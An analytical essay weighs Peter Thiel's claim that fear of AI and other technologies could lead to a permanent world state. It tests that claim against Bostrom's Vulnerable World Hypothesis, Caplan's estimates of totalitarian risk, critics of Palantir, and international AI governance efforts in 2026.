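But Thiel's charge that MIRI wanted to stop AI became much more accurate after he made it. In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) said it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to halt the most advanced AI "for a very long time", until the world finds a realistic way forward. By the time Thiel spoke with Robinson, MIRI, which he had helped to fund, was openly trying to stop AI rather than build it safely, as it had once hoped to do.

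Calling people "Luddites" doesn't answer their argument. One commenter in *Peter Thiel’s speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation*, a forum thread, pointed out that Thiel gave no argument about the risk from AI. Thiel seemed to half agree with Yudkowsky and objected mostly to his despair. At Stanford, Thiel said that nobody would ever know whether a superhuman AI was aligned, which he called "a very deep problem".

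### What Bostrom's paper says

Thiel's main evidence that fear of technology leads to a world state is Bostrom's 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Thiel described it to Cowen as a short essay "on how to stop all the AI risks", but it is about twenty pages long and covers much more than AI. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

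The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world moves far enough from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade.

The default condition is roughly how the world works now. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. Countries can't reliably solve global problems together when their vital security interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives. Many act for money or power, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable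 to be at all confident that it is false.

He then lists four things that could in theory stabilise such a world:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Ensure that there is no large population of actors with the usual wide range of human motives.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

At Stanford, Thiel read this list almost word for word as Bostrom's "four-part program", and joked that narrowing human motives didn't sound very compatible with diversity policies. Another complaint in the forum thread was that he had "grossly misquoted" the paper at Oxford. At Stanford he quoted it accurately enough, but Bostrom never offers the list as a programme. He considers each possibility and argues that restricting technology and changing people's motives hold only limited promise.

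Bostrom's view on restricting technology is surprisingly close to Thiel's. He says that stopping invention everywhere would do so much harm that it would itself be an existential catastrophe, which he calls "permanent stagnation". He prefers to slow down particularly dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

Thiel misrepresents Bostrom more seriously on motives. In the second Hoover Institution interview, he said that Bostrom's solution was to force people "to not have too diverse a set of views", because diverse views lead scientists to develop things they shouldn't. Bostrom is writing about motives, such as a willingness to kill millions, and he doubts that changing them would help much. Even halving the number of people who would destroy civilisation might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%, since a few of them could be enough to do it. He also lists bland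 conformity among the drawbacks of mass surveillance.

Thiel's claim about policing is better supported. He told Robinson that stopping dangerous AI would mean monitoring "every keystroke everywhere", which only slightly exaggerates one scene in Bostrom's paper. In what Bostrom calls the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck, AI software checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and officers can send a drone or a police unit. The authorities wouldn't need to break any codes, because they could see whatever people typed. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP. Because the surveillance relies on AI, the scene also supports Thiel's worry that AI is a centralising technology.

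Bostrom doesn't recommend building it. He concludes that his analysis gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason in their favour that other reasons could outweigh. He says he hasn't settled whether they would be desirable overall. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in some biology labs and better tracking of dangerous materials.

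Bostrom also takes Thiel's fear seriously. If a bad enough ideology or interest group captured a world government, he writes, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. This is a better argument that a world state would be permanent than Thiel gives in either of his long interviews. Thiel also complains that people who worry about existential risks each pick one and ignore the rest, and he wanted to put them all in a room to fight it out. Bostrom is a poor example of this, because he had already covered nuclear weapons, pathogens, climate change, AI and totalitarianism in one paper.

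Still, much of Thiel's point holds. Bostrom argues that a surveillance system might have to exist before anyone can see the threat it is meant to counter, and that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. He compares a country that refused such surveillance on privacy grounds to a failed state that shelters terrorists. He also says that one dominant superpower imposing its will in an emergency would be enough, as far as the hypothesis is concerned.

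Bostrom also describes something very like Thiel's route to the Antichrist. He writes that after bombs had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. So a respected philosopher did argue that safety might require measures most people would find appalling, and that people would accept them if frightened enough. Thiel overstates how far Bostrom endorses such measures. Thiel also says very little about what to do if the hypothesis is true, in which case rejecting Bostrom's remedies would not reduce the danger.

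### From a disguise to "legionnaires"

In October 2024 Thiel told Robinson that the Antichrist "probably presents as a great humanitarian", as a great philanthropist, and "as an effective altruist". An effective altruist could accept that without much discomfort, since a tyrant might well borrow the language of any admired cause.

In his San Francisco lectures of 2025, Thiel called Yudkowsky and Bostrom the Antichrist's "legionnaires". He did not call either man the Antichrist, but he was now accusing particular people of working for the thing he fears most. The accusation fits Bostrom badly, given what Bostrom had written about the capture of a world government.

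*EA as Antichrist*, an effective altruist's summary of Thiel's views, includes a premise that helps explain the harsher tone. In this account, the Antichrist promises peace and safety but creates a stagnant global state, and AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. It would follow that anyone who slows AI down helps the Antichrist, whatever they intend.

In Miami, Thiel had resisted that premise. When an audience member asked what forces could stop AI, he asked why AI should be the only technology that matters. He said that in the 1960s "technology" also meant new medicines, spaceships and better crops, and he called the narrowing to AI a symptom of the "centralizing stagnation" that people should be trying to escape. If he had kept that view, slowing AI would look like one setback among many, and it would be much harder to portray people who want to slow it as servants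 of the Antichrist.

Thiel was still speaking on the subject in 2026. In *Peter Thiel in Rome* (2026), the Jesuit priest Spadaro reports that Thiel gave four private lectures in Rome that March on the Bible, Christ and the end of time, and that news of them leaked almost immediately.

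## Is a world state the greater danger, as Thiel claims?

Thiel ranked the two dangers differently in different conversations. With Cowen, he rated a world state at least as dangerous as the other existential risks. In the first Hoover Institution interview he called it "as big as" the technological risks, and in the second, recorded the same day, he was much more worried about it. He also told Robinson that it is hard to put probabilities on any of this because there is only one world, which is a fair point but also applies to his own ranking.

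"More worried" could mean that a world state is more likely than a technological catastrophe, that it would be worse, or just that it needs more attention. Thiel switches between these meanings without saying so, and his case is much stronger for some than for others.

### Would the world fall apart instead?

Cowen thought "a collapse into a disorderly feudalism" was a much greater risk than a world state. On Conversations with Tyler, he said that the United States seemed to be getting more federal, that he could hardly imagine China taking over India, and that if the Middle East went very badly, nobody would end up ruling much of it.

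Thiel began with "Man, I don't know", then fell back on the Patriot Act and the financial surveillance that followed 9/11. He added that leaving the United States is much harder than it was 20 or 30 years ago. This is decent evidence that frightened governments watch people more closely, but not that they merge. A world in which 190 governments all read their citizens' bank statements would be unpleasant, but it still wouldn't have a world government.

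He gave a better example later that evening, apparently without connecting the two. Someone in the audience asked why no permissive country had become a haven for daring biotech. Thiel said the FDA, the American drug regulator, has a "global stranglehold". Most governments won't set looser rules than the FDA's, and Americans pay so much for drugs that developing one without access to their market rarely makes sense. If he is right, one country's regulator can leave drug developers few places to escape its rules, without a treaty or an army.

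I think this is about the best support he has for the fear that nobody will be able to opt out. But it also suggests that the world can control a technology quite tightly without a world state, which weakens the rest of his argument.

### Can treaties and safety tests do the job?

Haydn Belfield, an existential-risk researcher at Cambridge, answered Thiel's Oxford speech in Vox with *There’s no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world* (2023). He spends much of his time asking technologists to think about their responsibilities, and says they are not usually too fearful. He also denies that researchers in his field only want to slow technology down. Like Bostrom, they want to speed up protective technologies, an approach they call "differential technology development". One of his examples is Alvea, a startup that was trying to produce vaccines faster.

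Belfield would add stricter safety rules for biological laboratories, safety tests for high-risk AI, and agreements between countries, like the Paris climate agreement and the nuclear arms-control treaties. None of these measures requires a world government.

Thiel's best reply is that such rules fail as soon as somebody refuses them. At Stanford in 2022 he said that Bostrom's controls would fail if even one little island stayed outside them. A company that fails a safety test in one country can move to another. Countries with tests therefore have to pressure those without them, and it is hard to say how far that pressure would go.

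How much harm a single holdout could do depends on the technology. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the treaty against their spread, and the world has so far survived, partly because bombs are hard to make and other countries can deter a government that has a few. If one person could make a deadly pathogen in a garage, a single holdout might kill millions. The most advanced AI is more like nuclear weapons for now, since training it takes enormous data centres, though that could change.

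Even where enforcement must be global, it can be narrow. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants around the world but has never tried to control unrelated matters such as income tax. Thiel needs to explain why power over one dangerous technology would grow into power over everything, and his remark about Palo Alto losing its say only partly explains it.

Belfield is less convincing on Thiel himself. He says Thiel doesn't believe government action can help, but Thiel told Robinson that he wanted tougher negotiators for trade treaties. Belfield is better on the 193 acres that Thiel bought in New Zealand, reportedly for $13.5 million. A local in a pub pointed out the land to a friend of Belfield's and said people would go there for food and water if anything went bad. The story is hearsay, but it shows how a private refuge depends on its neighbours.

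### Is nobody worried about it?

Thiel's claim that "no one's worried" about a world state is wrong about the people he criticises. In 2008 Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which includes a chapter on "the totalitarian threat" by the economist Bryan Caplan. Writing for Econlib (2008), Caplan quoted his chapter's estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more.

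Caplan also described Thiel's mechanism 16 years before the Hoover interviews. In one "particularly scary scenario", overblown fears of doomsday become the rationale for a world government, which then turns totalitarian. He warned people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity that unification might be the greater threat, though he said he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

Caplan also gives an argument that Thiel leaves out for why a world state could be permanent. In passages that appeared on Econlib (2005), he asks whether totalitarian regimes have been short-lived by nature or by luck. Hitler's regime lost a war, and Mao's softened under his successor. Caplan argues that as long as free countries exist, a regime can't stop its future leaders from seeing how much better life is there, and some of them lose faith. Under a world state, leaders would have no free countries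 to compare with their own.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, lists technologies that Caplan thinks would increase the risk. They include better surveillance and longer lives for dictators, since a dictator who doesn't die isn't replaced by a successor who might loosen control. This is a little awkward for Thiel, who complained to Robinson that science had lost its old ambition to extend human life by centuries.

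Caplan's number doesn't much support Thiel's ranking either. If the risk is spread evenly, 5% over a thousand years is about 0.5% per century. Martin Rees, whom Robinson quoted to establish the danger of Armageddon, gave humanity no better than a 50% chance of surviving this century. By those guesses, technological catastrophe is about a hundred times likelier this century than a lasting totalitarian world state. I wouldn't rely on either figure, and the risk of tyranny may be far higher than average in the century that develops advanced AI. But anyone who thinks the world state is likelier needs a reason to change these estimates substantially.

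Thiel was closer to the truth about how little work is being done on the risk. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower than Caplan does, but it calls the area "highly neglected" and knew of nobody working on it full-time. That has begun to change. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), written for 80,000 Hours, argues that advanced AI could concentrate power far more than anything so far, and the organisation now considers this among the most pressing issues in the world. Hadshar is mostly concerned that people might use AI to take power, which differs from Thiel's worry that they might do so to stop AI.

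Neglect is a good reason to look at a problem, because the first people to work on it may find easy things to do. But neglect alone can't tell us which problem comes first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that technology has a 10% chance of ruining the future this century and 10,000 people are working to prevent that, while a permanent tyranny has a 1% chance of doing the same and 100 people are working on it.

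Suppose 100 more people could work on either risk. If they could cut the technological risk from 10% to 9.9%, they would remove 0.1 percentage points. If they could cut the risk of tyranny from 1% to 0.95%, they would remove only 0.05 points, so they should work on the technological risk. But if they could cut the risk of tyranny to 0.8%, they would remove 0.2 points and should work on that instead. Tyranny is equally neglected in both cases, so the better choice depends on how much the newcomers can do about it, which Thiel says very little about.

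### Extinction is irreversible too

Thiel's other reason to fear a world state is that nobody could reverse it, but nobody can reverse extinction either. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) counts both as existential catastrophes. He uses the term to mean "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which could be a world without humans, a world where civilisation never recovers, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. Permanence puts a world state in this category but doesn't make it a greater danger than extinction. If anything, extinction is more certain to be permanent, since people living under a tyranny might eventually overthrow it.

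Thiel could answer that much of what he calls Armageddon would not cause extinction. A nuclear war that killed a third of humanity would be worse than anything in history, but the survivors might rebuild and be free. A tyranny that never ended could be a greater loss. So his ranking is more plausible for some catastrophes than for others, and he rarely says which he has in mind.

Ord also helps Thiel explain how a world state that is supposed to be irreversible could collapse into Armageddon. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Ord says that a dystopia only has to destroy almost all of humanity's potential, and doesn't have to be impossible to escape. A regime that lasted until something else wiped everyone out would qualify. If people recovered afterwards with their prospects intact, Ord would call it a dark age. Thiel's sequence of a failed world state followed by destruction fits this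 definition quite well.

### Would a surveillance state make anyone safer?

A writer who wants faster technological progress makes the strongest secular case for Thiel's claim, in an essay replying to Bostrom. The essay argues that a global surveillance state would probably make catastrophe more likely, and leaves aside whether such a state would be pleasant to live in.

The argument is that a government that has to prevent disasters for centuries must stay in power that long, so its rulers would hunt down dissenters and look for groups to blame when things went wrong. They would also hold back the economy more than safety required, because new industries create newly rich people who want a share of power, as merchants did under feudalism.

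The rulers of a world state would also need weapons. Bostrom himself suggests that a world authority could keep a nuclear arsenal in case a country tried to break away, and his surveillance scheme would rely on AI. The rulers would have strong reasons to develop some of the most dangerous technologies while stopping everyone else from working on defences.

The power to prevent a catastrophe also wouldn't guarantee that anyone used it well. Governments could already stop subsidising fossil fuels and wasteful farming, but they mostly don't, because the people who receive the subsidies care more about them than the people who pay for them. A world government would have the same weakness, and it would have no other governments to compete with.

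I find this part of the essay persuasive because it assumes only that the rulers of the world would behave like other rulers, and doesn't depend on scripture or a theory of crowds. It is also a reply to the complaint that Thiel merely prefers one disaster to another. If the surveillance state would itself be likely to cause mass death, accepting it may not make us much safer.

The essay's remedy, faster progress, is shakier. It relies on the claim that most dangerous inventions have an antidote, such as a vaccine for an engineered virus. If Bostrom's urn held just one black ball and its antidote, someone drawing one ball at a time would have a 50% chance of getting the black one first, whereas someone drawing both together would never face the danger without the cure. But an antidote has to be distributed as well as invented. A murderer needs to release a virus only once, while a vaccine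 has to reach billions of people, so even if both arrived on the same day, the virus could spread before enough people were vaccinated.

The essayist also concedes that a moderate increase in the kind of international policing that has restrained nuclear weapons could reduce risk without the dangers of a world state. Belfield wants something close to this, so the best argument against the surveillance state is no objection to most of his programme.

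### Palantir

Critics ask why a man so afraid of surveillance co-founded Palantir. Guerra (2026) points out in *Peter Thiel and the Politics of the Antichrist* that major security and intelligence agencies around the world have used Gotham, one of the company's main products, for years. According to The Nerd Reich's *How to Purge Palantir*, an adviser to the Pope accused Thiel of building the machinery he warns against.

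In a *New York Times* interview in June 2025, the columnist Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel that an Antichrist who used fear of technology to impose order might well use the tools Thiel was building. The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* credits Douthat for raising this, though it is scornful of the interview in general. According to Know Your Meme, Thiel replied that there are many different scenarios and "I obviously don’t think that’s what I’m doing."

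That is a denial without a reason. A commenter on the blog of Joe Lonsdale, another Palantir co-founder, tried to supply one, saying that the company prevents far more authoritarianism than it enables and is libertarian at heart. The argument has some merit, because if good software lets the police find a few terrorists, the public may never get frightened enough to accept something worse. But the software works the same way whoever uses it, and the founders' intentions won't bind whichever government buys it next.

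The charge of hypocrisy weakens Thiel's evidence more than his claim about world government. He relies on the monitoring that followed 9/11, and Palantir has always sold tools to the agencies that do such work. He could still be right about world government, though, and selling to many rival governments is different from building a single one.

Fortune (2026) argues that Thiel's real target is the regulatory state, including the EU's AI Act and people who want Palantir to explain its surveillance algorithms. If so, he is opposing one of the few checks on surveillance that don't depend on trusting Palantir's founders.

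### AI governance in late 2026

Thiel's theory implies that people will move towards a world state as AI gets more frightening. By late 2026 AI was much more capable than when he spoke to Robinson, and many more people with power were saying they were afraid of it. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that in November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries for a global framework to manage AI risks, with independent oversight.

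The agreement countries signed that month was much weaker. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

The tougher proposals were national. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training. The same month, President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

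Thiel can fairly claim that the first half of his prediction came true, since fear of AI did lead people, including the head of a leading AI company, to ask for more government power. But they mostly asked their own governments for it, and the two countries that any world state would need refused to sign even a statement that set no limits. So far, this looks more like the divided world Cowen describes than Thiel's united one.

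A few months of diplomacy can't refute Thiel, though. He never gave a date, and one terrible accident could change minds as quickly as 9/11 did. His theory is also consistent with Trump's refusal, since he has called the United States a natural candidate for both the Antichrist and the force that restrains it. The evidence for Thiel would be stronger if an international body gained the power to shut down a laboratory in a country that had never agreed to its rules, and then began to use that power for other things.
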